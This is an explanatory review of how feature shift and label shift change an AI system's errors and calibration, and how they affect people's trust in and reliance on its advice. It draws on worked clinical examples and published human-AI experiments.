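# Feature shift and label shift in human-AI decision making: how each affects trust and reliance, and how experiments induce them

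## What feature shift and label shift are, and how reliance is measured

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data an AI system learned from and the data people later use it on. In human-AI decision making, where a system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice, this mismatch can make the advice worse without any warning to the person. Two basic forms are feature shift, in which the inputs change, and label shift, in which some outcomes become more or less common.

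A model might estimate whether a patient has pneumonia from the patient's age, symptoms and chest X-ray. Its developers used records from a hospital where most patients were over sixty. Feature shift occurs if a university clinic then adopts the model for patients in their twenties. These patients differ from those in the records, but on the simplest assumption, a patient of a given age, with given symptoms and a given X-ray, is as likely to have pneumonia as before. Label shift occurs if the original hospital keeps using the model into a summer when pneumonia has become rare. Patients with the disease look the same as before, and so do patients without it, but far fewer of the hospital's patients have it.

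Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues list clinical cases close to both feature shift and label shift in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*. Models trained on mostly white patient groups may do worse on patients from other groups, and pneumonia models for chest X-rays performed poorly when moved to hospitals with different rates of the disease. A doctor who uses such a model faces different errors in the two situations and sees different signs that something is wrong, so there is reason to expect the two shifts to damage reliance in different ways. Testing this requires definitions that distinguish the shifts and a measure of reliance that separates changes in the doctor's behaviour from changes in the model's advice.

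### Two ways to split one distribution

Let x stand for the inputs and y for the outcome. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into a product in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x)

p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the first product, p(x) is the frequency of each kind of patient and p(y|x) is the chance of disease for a patient of that kind. In the second, p(y) is the base rate, or prevalence, of the disease, and p(x|y) is the frequency of each kind of patient among people who have the disease, or among people who do not. Feature shift, which most of the technical literature calls covariate shift, changes p(x) without changing p(y|x). Label shift changes p(y) without changing p(x|y).

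A change in one of the two marginals, p(x) and p(y), usually changes the other, so checking which has changed is not a reliable way to identify the shift. Under label shift, the new p(x) is the sum, over outcomes, of the new p(y) times the old p(x|y). It changes too unless sick and healthy patients have the same distribution of features, in which case no model could use those features to tell them apart. Under feature shift, the new p(y) is the sum, over inputs, of the new p(x) times the old p(y|x). It changes whenever the new patients are at higher or lower risk on average than the patients they replace.

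For example, suppose that fever is the only input and that 500 of the 1,000 patients in the training data had the disease. Of those 500, 450 had fever, as did 150 of the 500 healthy patients. Later, only 360 in 1,000 patients have fever.

| | Training data | After feature shift | After label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever, per 1,000 | 600 | 360 | 360 |
| Patients with the disease, per 1,000 | 500 | 350 | 100 |
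| Share of feverish patients who have the disease | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Share of patients with the disease who have fever | 90% | 77% | 90% |

A clinic that counts fevers and confirmed diagnoses sees the same fall in fevers in both cases, and a fall in diagnoses in both. The cases differ in the last two rows, which the clinic can find out only by testing the old conditional rates against the new patients. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) study methods for estimating how common each class is in new data. They single out the variants of covariate shift in which the base rate also changes, and argue that researchers have neglected them.

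The two definitions overlap when the input fully determines the outcome. For example, if every photograph shows clearly whether its subject is a dog, then p(y|x) is 0 or 1 for every input, and a change in the share of dogs does not alter it. Such a change therefore satisfies both definitions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this as a degenerate case in which both assumptions hold at once, but many experiments use images with a clear right answer.

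### Which way the causes run

Which factor stays fixed depends on how the data are generated. Sometimes the inputs cause the outcome, as when a model uses age, smoking and blood pressure to predict whether someone will have a heart attack within ten years. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) argues that the mechanism that turns causes into effects is independent of how often the causes occur, so a change in p(x) is no reason to expect a change in p(y|x). Feature shift is then the natural assumption. The paper also cautions that learning from a finite sample favours simple rules that fit well where training cases were plentiful but may fit badly elsewhere. The model's estimate of p(y|x), and so its advice, can therefore be wrong for the new inputs even if the true p(y|x) has not changed.

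In diagnosis, the label (the disease) usually causes the features (the symptoms). *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of the start of flu season, when pneumonia cases surge and a patient with symptoms becomes more likely to have pneumonia, but how pneumonia produces symptoms hardly changes. Because p(x|y) is stable in this case, label shift is the natural assumption.

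The younger patients at the university clinic fit neither pattern neatly, because age is a risk factor for the disease whereas symptoms are its effects. Write v for age and keep x for the symptoms and the X-ray. Suppose that only the age mix changes, so that at each age the disease is as common as before and produces the same symptoms. Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x,v) = p(x|y,v) p(y|v) / p(x|v)

and no term on the right depends on how many patients there are of each age. A model that takes age as an input therefore faces a clean feature shift. Remove age from the inputs and this is no longer true. The model now needs p(y|x), which averages over the ages of the patients who show those symptoms, and that average moves with the age mix. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) contains a proof that in this situation both p(y|x) and p(y) generally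 change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), which works with the same three variables of disease, symptoms and age, adds that p(x|y) can change as well. The same students arriving at the same clinic may thus produce a feature shift for one model and, for another, a mixture that meets neither definition. It depends on what the developers chose to feed the model.

### Concept shift, and some confusing names

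In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the correct answer for the same patient is now different. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks it as the most severe form of distribution shift and traces it to changes in diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines or outcome definitions. The cases that Finlayson and colleagues collect include the shifting criteria for sepsis and the reclassification of autism in the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual.

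The bare formula does not quite separate concept shift from label shift, since p(y|x) moves in both. In the table above it fell from 75% to 25% for feverish patients merely because the disease became rare. Under label shift, however, it moves by a fixed rule:

new odds of disease given x = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

In the example, the base-rate odds fall from 1:1 to 1:9. This divides every patient's odds by nine, so a feverish patient's odds go from 3:1 to 1:3. Concept shift need not change every patient's odds by the same factor. A new definition may leave some patients' diagnoses unchanged and reverse others.

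A change in how a label is defined can look like label shift if one looks only at the totals. Finlayson and colleagues cite research on American hospitals after public insurers introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, while reported mortality among these patients fell. A real epidemic would also raise p(y), but the falling mortality suggests that hospitals had begun to apply the label to milder cases, which would mean that p(x|y) changed too.

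Papers use different terms for these shifts, and sometimes use the same term for different shifts. González and colleagues list several other names for label shift, including prior probability shift, target shift, class-prior change and global drift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines feature shift in the usual way but calls it individual selection bias. Some texts use "label shift" to mean concept shift. The formulas vary too. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) defines prior probability shift as a change in p(y) with p(y|x) fixed, where the usual definition fixes p(x|y). Under Groh's definition, every prior probability shift is also a covariate shift, because p(y) cannot change while p(y|x) is fixed unless p(x) changes. When a paper reports an effect of "label shift", the reader therefore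 has to check which quantity the experimenters held constant.

Groh also makes a more basic objection, that most real shifts change features, labels and the relation between them together. This seems true of hospitals. When a model moves from a specialist centre to a community clinic, the patients, prevalence, scanners and recording habits may all change at once. This is a reason to interpret field data carefully and to run experiments, where a researcher can change one factor while holding the other constant.

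### Trust, reliance and the two-step procedure

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from older research on automation and illustrates it with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by recording decisions.

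People's reported trust and reliance are only loosely related to whether they follow an AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw explanations with the advice followed correct advice more often than those who did not, but the two groups' average trust was almost identical (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale). A fall in reported trust after a shift would therefore be weak evidence that people had stopped following the AI.

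Reliance is harder to observe than it sounds, because a person who gives the AI's answer may have reached it unaided. The standard remedy is a two-step procedure, which comes from research on how people take advice from other people. The participant first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues define two ratios on the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

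- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their answer.

In a hypothetical example, two doctors, Ames and Boyd, each judge whether the same 100 X-rays show pneumonia. Each doctor's first answers match the model's in 70 cases, of which 60 are right and 10 wrong. In 20 cases the doctor is wrong and the model right, and in the last 10 the doctor is right and the model wrong. Ames switches to the model's answer in 12 of the 20 and keeps the first answer in 7 of the last 10, which gives a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 70%. Boyd switches in 6 of the 20 and keeps the first answer in 1 of the last 10, which gives a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 10%. If both keep their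 answers wherever the model agrees with them, Ames ends with 79 correct diagnoses and Boyd with 67.

Yet the two doctors' final answers match the model's equally often, in 85 of 100 cases, and both doctors switch to its answer in 15 of 30 disagreements. A third doctor who gave the same first answers but never looked at the advice would still agree with the model in 70 cases. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which also reports agreement and switching, restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the person and the model initially disagree.

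Distribution shift makes the problem worse. Suppose a shift damages the model so that it matches Ames's first answers in only 50 cases instead of 70, and Ames still switches to the model's answer in half of their disagreements. Agreement falls from 85 to 75 cases even though she switches at the same rate. An experimenter who looked only at agreement would conclude that she had noticed the shift and become more cautious.

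RAIR and RSR are best read together. In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, where participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, the control group had a RAIR of 29.59% and an RSR of 71.87%. The paper takes the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants still gave in to wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost as often as they accepted right advice. A more natural reading is that they seldom changed their minds and barely distinguished good advice from bad. Participants given explanations accepted right advice 38.87% of the time and wrong advice 30.55% of the time, a modest sign of discrimination. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies the two-step procedure to advice from language models, divides the first rate by the second, so that a value of 1 means no discrimination. On that index the control group scores about 1.05 and the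 group with explanations about 1.27.

The choice of cases also matters, because an accurate model makes few errors from which to compute RSR. Schemmer and colleagues therefore gave each participant 16 reviews, half of which the model had misclassified, although its overall accuracy was 86%. As a result, participants saw a model that was far less accurate than the one the experiment was supposed to represent, and they may have adjusted to that lower accuracy.

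*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews current practice across 22 experiments. Twenty use the two-step procedure, at least in part, ten report RAIR, nine report RSR and eight report agreement. These counts make the field's practice look somewhat better than it is, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses both RAIR and RSR outside medicine's usual imaging tasks, in an experiment where lay participants chose between common cold, influenza and dengue.

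The studies in the review also define "over-reliance" differently. Ten of the 22 follow the older convention, under which a person over-relies whenever they end up with the AI's wrong answer, even if they held that answer before seeing the advice. By that definition, Ames over-relies in 13 of the model's 20 errors, or 65%. The figure is 3 out of 10 if we count only the cases in which wrong advice changed her mind. Over-reliance rates from studies that use different conventions are therefore not comparable.

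Of the gaps Raees and Papangelis identify, the most awkward for research on shift is that few studies track reliance over time. A single RAIR for a whole session mixes cases from before and after a shift. Splitting the session at the shift solves this but leaves fewer cases in each denominator, and RSR may have only a handful to begin with.

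## How each shift changes the AI's errors

How much a person should rely on an AI after a shift depends on which cases it now gets wrong, and overall accuracy does not show this. The effect of each shift is easy to see in an artificial example, which can change one thing at a time.

Suppose an AI judges whether patients have a disease. Of every 1,000 patients, 900 belong to group A, which was common in the training data, and 100 to group B, which was rare. Half of each group is sick. The AI judges 90% of group A and 70% of group B correctly, and within each group it is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients.

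The AI then calls 440 of the 500 sick patients positive (405 from group A and 35 from group B) and misses 60. It also calls 440 of the 500 healthy patients negative and raises 60 false alarms. Its accuracy is therefore 88%. Its positive predictive value (the share of its positive calls that are correct) and its negative predictive value (the share of its negative calls that are correct) are both 440 out of 500, also 88%. The table shows how these figures change if group B grows to half of all patients, or if the share of sick patients falls from 50% to 10%.

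| | Before any shift | After feature shift | After label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from group B, per 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Sick patients, per 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 80% | 88% |
| Positive predictive value | 88% | 80% | 45% |
| Negative predictive value | 88% | 80% | 98.5% |
| Errors, per 1,000 | 120 | 200 | 120 |
| Share of errors from group B | 25% | 75% | 25% |
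| Share of errors that are false alarms | 50% | 50% | 90% |

### When unfamiliar patients become common

Feature shift changes only the size of each group. Patients in each group are as likely to be sick as before, and the AI is as likely to be right about them. As group B grows and group A shrinks, errors rise from 30 to 150 in group B and fall from 90 to 50 in group A.

Positive and negative calls lose reliability equally, but only because half of each group is sick. If the disease were rarer in group B than in group A, the base rate would fall as group B grew, and positive calls would lose more reliability than negative ones.

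Users could in principle detect these problems from the AI's confidence. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that 80% of the patients it gives an 80% chance of disease have the disease. A model that had learned p(y|x) exactly would stay calibrated under any feature shift, because feature shift changes only the mix of patients. Every patient with a score of 80% would still have an 80% chance of disease, so 80% of any group of such patients would be sick.

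In the example, an AI that attached 90% confidence to its predictions in group A and 70% to those in group B would be calibrated before and after the shift. Its average confidence would fall from 88% to 80%, matching its accuracy. A second AI that makes the same predictions but attaches 88% confidence to all of them would also be calibrated before the shift, so both would pass a calibration check on familiar data. After the shift, the second AI would be over-confident by eight percentage points.

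Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that a feature shift leaves the link between score and outcome unchanged exactly when, for each score, the average true chance of the outcome among cases with that score stays the same. Meeting this condition does not guarantee good calibration. In their example, cases with a score of 75% have a true chance of 50% both before and after the inputs shift, so the model remains as badly calibrated as it was.

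Real models tend to break the condition because their estimates of p(y|x) can be wrong where training data were thin. Training usually minimises the average error over all training cases, so if group A outnumbers group B by nine to one, a small improvement on group A can outweigh a much larger loss on group B. Where there are no training cases, very different rules can fit the data equally well. Groh gives the example of photographs that show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can fit these by using the background, and will then misjudge a cow on a beach.

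Groh also cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit of commercial software that classifies faces by gender. The error rate was below 1% for men with light skin but reached 35% for women with dark skin, and the most common benchmarks for such software consisted mainly of light-skinned faces. Even small differences in the data can lower accuracy. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections, closely following the original procedures, existing models were 3% to 15% less accurate.

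Dong and colleagues found that a model's confidence often does not fall along with its accuracy. They trained networks on two collections of digit images and tested them on a third. When the third collection was photographs of house numbers, a small network called LeNet-5 had a calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 61.9 percentage points. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by one constant factor, reduced the error only to 61.3. Calibration that used labels from the new collection reduced it to about 1. The network could therefore have given well-calibrated probabilities for the new images, but the old images did not contain the information needed to set them.

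Dong and colleagues treat this as pure feature shift, although the collections may also differ in how often each digit appears. Such a difference could hardly explain a 60-point gap if the network recognised every digit well in familiar images. The test is severe, however. The same network's error was 22.9 points when the unfamiliar set was handwritten digits from a US postal collection.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic changes, including new scanners, tissue stains and populations. They trained 420 models on eight image tasks. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. For single models, adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data also improved calibration on shifted images.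 But in five of the eight tasks, better calibration on shifted images tended to come with worse calibration on familiar ones.

Four of the eight tasks also involve changes in prevalence, so the study does not isolate feature shift. Still, three of the five tasks with this trade-off have no listed prevalence change, and the A/B example suggests how the trade-off can arise. Lowering the AI's uniform confidence from 88% to 80% would make it calibrated after the shift but under-confident before it. To be calibrated in both settings, the AI would need a different confidence level for each group.

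### When the disease becomes rare

Label shift leaves the AI's error rates within each outcome unchanged. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, points out that if p(x|y) is fixed, then so is the distribution, within each outcome, of anything computed from x. This includes the AI's call, so the AI still catches 88% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 88% of healthy ones (its specificity).

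What changes is the number of patients to whom each rate applies. There are now 100 sick patients, of whom the AI catches 88 and misses 12. There are 900 healthy patients, of whom it clears 792 and wrongly calls 108 positive. With π for the base rate, the positive predictive value is

PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

which here is 88/(88 + 108), or about 45%. The negative predictive value is 792/(792 + 12), or about 98.5%. The AI makes 120 errors per 1,000 patients, as it did before, but 108 of them are now false alarms instead of 60. A positive call has become slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

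A simulation in *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (2020) shows the same pattern. The two classes were equally common when the classifier was built, and then one of them rose to 80% of 10,000 new cases. The old classifier got 1,269 of the 8,000 common cases and 319 of the 2,000 rare ones wrong, about 16% of each. Its overall error rate was therefore also about 16%, the same as would be expected with equal classes. But these counts imply that its predictions of the common class were right 95% of the time and its predictions of the rare class only 57% of the time.

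Accuracy stays constant in both cases because the AI does equally well on the two outcomes. In general,

accuracy = sensitivity × π + specificity × (1 − π)

so it moves with the base rate whenever sensitivity and specificity differ. An AI with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81% is also 88% accurate when half of the patients are sick. When only 10% are sick, its accuracy falls to 82.4%. If the two rates are swapped, accuracy rises to 93.6%. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, give the limit: accuracy under label shift can fall as far as the AI's accuracy on its worst class, which happens if every new case belongs to that class.

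Stable or even rising accuracy is therefore no evidence that the advice is as useful as before. In the main example, a rule that called every patient healthy would now be right 90% of the time, more often than the AI. For similar reasons, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracy directly between samples with different prevalence is generally not meaningful.

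### Correcting a score for the new base rate

The AI's probabilities go wrong under label shift too, but the odds rule given earlier can repair them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives a general form of it, for any number of outcomes, from Bayes' rule, which gives, before and after the shift,

p_old(y|x) = p(x|y) p_old(y) / p_old(x)

p_new(y|x) = p(x|y) p_new(y) / p_new(x)

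Since p(x|y) is the same in both lines, dividing the second by the first removes it:

p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x) × [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] × [p_old(x) / p_new(x)]

The last factor is the same for every outcome, so nobody needs to know its value. It is enough to multiply each old probability by the change in that outcome's base rate and then rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) × p_new(y) / p_old(y)

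For a positive call with a score of 0.88, the product is 0.88 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.176 for disease and 0.12 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.216 for no disease. The corrected score is 0.176/(0.176 + 0.216), or about 0.45, which matches the new positive predictive value. The same correction lowers group-specific scores, from 0.90 to 0.50 in group A and from 0.70 to 0.21 in group B.

The correction is only as good as the scores it uses. Suppose the AI gives positive calls a score of 0.98, but only 88% of them are right. The formula lowers the score to 0.84, while the true figure is 45%, so the overestimate grows from 10 points to 39. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider any such adjustment unjustified if the original probabilities are poor.

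With good scores, the correction can change a score of 50% in a two-outcome problem, whereas temperature scaling leaves it at 50% whatever the constant. When positives fall from 50% to 10% of cases, that score should become 10%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that, across 30 medical tasks, calibration error grew as the base rate moved away from its value in development. Temperature scaling did not solve the problem, but recalibration with the new prevalences kept the error close to zero. The more recent calibration studies mostly concern changed inputs or mixed shifts, and *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) still describes the effect of prevalence as often overlooked.

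No such formula exists for feature shift. In the A/B example, feature shift does not change the base rate, so the correction would leave every score unchanged, including the 88% that the AI wrongly assigns to group B. When feature shift changes the base rate, the correction can make correct scores wrong. In the fever example from the previous section, feature shift reduced the share of sick patients from 50% to 35%, but 75% of feverish patients still had the disease. A clinic that mistook this for label shift and applied the formula would cut a correct score of 75% to 62%.

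The nearest counterpart for feature shift is importance weighting, which Liu and colleagues describe. It weights each training case by p_new(x)/p_old(x) and refits the model. In the example, each training case from group B would count five times as much as before, and each from group A about 0.56 times as much. The method reweights training data instead of adjusting a finished score, and it needs training cases that resemble the new ones. If the training data had no cases from group B, there would be nothing to weight. Dong and colleagues note that the method is also unstable when the ratio is very large.

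### When to follow the AI

The two shifts call for different changes in reliance. For example, suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy patients in both groups, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's. In group A before any shift, the AI is right and the doctor wrong in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse is true in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). So when they disagree, the AI is right 69% of the time. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

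| When the doctor disagrees with the AI, how often the AI is right | Before any shift | After feature shift | After label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, AI says positive | 69% | 69% | 20% |
| Group A, AI says negative | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| Group B, AI says positive | 37% | 37% | 6% |
| Group B, AI says negative | 37% | 37% | 84% |

Feature shift does not change any of these figures. Both before and after the shift, the doctor makes the fewest errors by siding with the AI in group A and keeping her own answer in group B. But she should now switch to the AI's answer in 41% of their disagreements, down from 86%, because a much larger share of the disagreements concerns group B. A doctor who always followed the AI, regardless of group, would do reasonably well before the shift and much worse after it.

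When she and the AI disagree after label shift, she does best in both groups by siding with the one that says the patient is healthy. In group B, this means accepting the AI's negative calls even though it is less accurate than she is, because most patients are now healthy. The figures assume that her first answers do not yet account for the lower base rate, and that a missed case is no worse than a false alarm. If a missed case were nine times as bad, she should act whenever the risk of disease exceeded 10%. She should then act on a positive AI call that she disagreed with in group A, where the risk in such cases is 20%, but not in group B, where it is 6%.

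Relying less on the AI for every patient is a poor response to either shift. After the feature shift, the doctor's accuracy is 80% whether she always follows the AI or always ignores it, but 85% if she follows it only in group A. After the label shift, her accuracy is 80% if she ignores the AI, 88% if she always follows it, and about 95% if she accepts a positive answer only when she and the AI both give it.

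## What users can notice, and how they adjust their trust

A doctor can follow the AI selectively only if she realises that something has changed and works out what. One argument holds that this is easier under feature shift than under label shift. A single case can reveal feature shift, such as a twenty-year-old patient at a clinic whose model was trained on patients over sixty, or a four-word review given to a classifier trained on long ones. Under label shift, every patient looks like patients the doctor has met before, and only the proportions differ. She can discover this by keeping count over many cases, or by learning from another source that the disease has become rare. If the argument is right, people should adjust sooner to feature shift, but the evidence for the argument's steps is uneven.

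### How much one case can reveal

Suppose an observer is weighing two possibilities, that a particular shift has happened and that it has not. Each new case x multiplies the odds of a shift by p_new(x)/p_old(x). Under label shift p(x|y) stays fixed, so this factor equals

p_new(x)/p_old(x) = Σ p_old(y|x) × p_new(y)/p_old(y)

where the sum runs over the outcomes. It is a weighted average of the changes in the base rates. When the share of sick patients falls from 50% to 10%, the ratio is 0.2 for disease and 1.8 for health. No single patient, however healthy they look, can therefore multiply the odds of a shift by more than 1.8. Feature shift has no such ceiling. In the A/B example, where group B grows from 10% to 50% of patients, one patient from group B multiplies the odds by five. A kind of patient who never occurred before settles the matter at once.

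A doctor who learns every diagnosis can detect a large label shift quickly. If the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, ten patients of whom only one is sick multiply the odds that the rate has changed by 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40. Small changes in the rate of a rare disease are much harder to detect. If the rate falls from 10% to 5%, a hundred patients of whom five are sick multiply the odds by only about 5. These figures assume an ideal observer who knows which change to look for and never loses count, so a real doctor would do worse.

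Feature shift is not always visible either. A doctor can see that a patient is young, but she may not see that a new scanner has altered the images in a way that affects the model. Models were less accurate even on the closely rebuilt image collections mentioned earlier. A case that is unusual for the AI may also be routine for the doctor. A physician who treats students every day sees nothing odd in a twenty-year-old patient, and would be suspicious only if she knew who was in the training data.

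The next table adds the doctor from the previous section to the A/B example and lists some things she could keep track of. She diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| | Needs known outcomes? | Before any shift | After feature shift | After label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from group B | No | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Patients the AI calls positive | No | 50% | 50% | 20% |
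| AI gives the doctor's own first answer | No | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| AI proves right | Yes | 88% | 80% | 88% |
| Positive calls that prove false | Yes | 12% | 20% | 55% |

Users can notice label shift without feedback, because the AI now calls a fifth of patients positive instead of half. A doctor who notices this might wrongly conclude that the AI has begun to miss cases, when its negative calls are now more likely to be correct and its positive calls less likely.

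Outside knowledge can make label shift easier to recognise than feature shift. A doctor who hears that pneumonia season is over knows that the base rate has fallen before she sees her next patient. She may not act on this knowledge, however, because people often give base rates too little weight.

### Noticing that advice has got worse

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) tested whether people notice when advice gets worse. In four small experiments, 131 participants sorted either abstract shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-generated. They first judged 216 images alone. On a later day they judged the same images with advice from a supposed AI, whose accuracy the experimenters controlled. The advice had a 90% chance of being right for 72 trials, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24, and then 90% again for the last 72. The published procedure mentions feedback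 on correctness only for practice trials, so participants apparently had to judge the advice without being told the right answers.

Participants rated their trust and distrust after every second block and again at the end. Neither rating changed substantially after the drop to 75%. Trust fell and distrust rose only after the blocks at 60% and 45%, which suggests that people noticed the decline late. The paper's abstract states that trust rose after the decline, but the results, discussion and conclusion all report a fall.

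The first drop in accuracy should have raised errors per block from two or three to six. An AI that was still 90% accurate would make six or more errors in only about 3% of blocks, so anyone who spotted every error would have had good reason to be suspicious. Participants presumably missed some errors, since they made mistakes on the task themselves.

When the advice improved again, participants' performance recovered but their trust did not. Their ability to tell the two categories apart, on a scale where zero means guessing, was 2.0 before the decline, about 1.35 during it and 2.0 afterwards. They also reported using the advice as much as they had at the start. An experimenter who relied on the trust ratings would have inferred lasting damage that did not appear in their performance.

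The experimenters scattered the errors at random, so users could not spot them from an image's appearance or the AI's answer. This decline in accuracy was neither a feature shift nor a label shift. As in label shift, no single case looked odd, but label shift would have concentrated the errors in one kind of answer, which should make them easier to spot.

Even with complete feedback, people adjust their beliefs about an AI's accuracy too little. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, showed 240 participants the correct answer after each of 30 trials and asked how likely the AI was to be right on the next one. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Slow learning matters most for label shift, because people without outside knowledge can recognise it only by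 seeing many cases.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Users often don't find out whether their own judgment or the model's was right. A college that rejects an applicant never learns how that applicant would have done, and a long-term investment takes years to judge. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, argue that without this feedback, people judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident.

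Participants predicted whether one person at a speed-dating event would want to see the other again, following the two-step procedure with a model's prediction as the advice. A pilot study with 315 people had identified the cases people felt confident about and, among those, the ones the majority got wrong. This let the experimenters vary the model's agreement with people while holding its accuracy constant. For each case where they made the model contradict a correct majority, they also made it contradict an incorrect majority on another case.

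The first experiment, with 301 participants, began with 20 cases that people felt confident about. The model agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but was 70% accurate in every group. All groups then received identical advice on ten harder cases. Participants in the 100% agreement group switched to the model's answers more often than those in the 40% group, a medium-sized difference (0.49 standard deviations). They also thought the model was more accurate and more competent. Agreement made them more willing to follow both its right and wrong answers, but no better at telling the two apart.

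In the second experiment, 466 participants learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. This figure affected how much they relied on the model afterwards, but how often they had agreed with it earlier no longer had a clear effect. Among participants told 80%, those who had agreed with the model more often relied on it slightly less, though the difference was not statistically significant. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with the model began to doubt themselves when they learned it was highly accurate.

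The third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed with it. Confident disagreement reduced reliance among participants whose agreements were also mostly confident (by 0.27 standard deviations for switching), but had no significant effect among those whose agreements were mostly on cases they were unsure about. This result is weaker than the others because the four groups turned out to differ in their overall level of agreement. To equalise the groups, Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on at most eight of the first twelve cases.

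A doctor who judged the AI by how often it agreed with her overall would grow slightly warier after the feature shift in the table, where agreement falls from 73% to 68%. She would notice no change after the label shift, where agreement stays at 73%. Her error rate and the AI's are each the same for sick and healthy patients, so changing the mix of patients does not change how often she and the AI agree.

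That result depends on her not adapting. If she knows that the disease has become rare and diagnoses fewer patients with it, she will disagree with more of the AI's positive calls, and the heuristic will shift her trust in the right direction. Under feature shift, the heuristic works best when she finds the unfamiliar patients easy. If they are hard for her too, she will disagree hesitantly, and hesitant disagreement did little to reduce reliance in the third experiment. The heuristic works worst when she and the AI misread the new patients in the same way, because agreement stays high and she has no reason to doubt the AI or herself. The experiments on feature shift examine how often people agree with an AI on unfamiliar cases.

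### Confident errors

Many systems display a confidence score with their advice. A low score on an unfamiliar case is a useful warning, but a high score on a wrong answer damages users' trust. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured that damage with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

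For the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was generally higher when it was right. A second group had the same experience except on questions 11 to 15, where the AI was wrong each time with a confidence of 70% to 100%. These five errors lowered the average bet from 7 to 5 cents and the share of correct decisions from 89% to 78%. For a third group, the AI was right on those five questions but with a confidence of only 10% to 40%, which did less harm. After the five questions, participants earned 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 in the third group and 4.0 in the second.

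Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five errors, participants bet an average of 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents from then on, compared with 6.6 and 6.8 cents in the control group, so their bets had not recovered by the end. Yet their decisions improved from 86% to 90% correct, close to the control group's 92%. After nine errors, the improvement was larger, from 72% to 84%.

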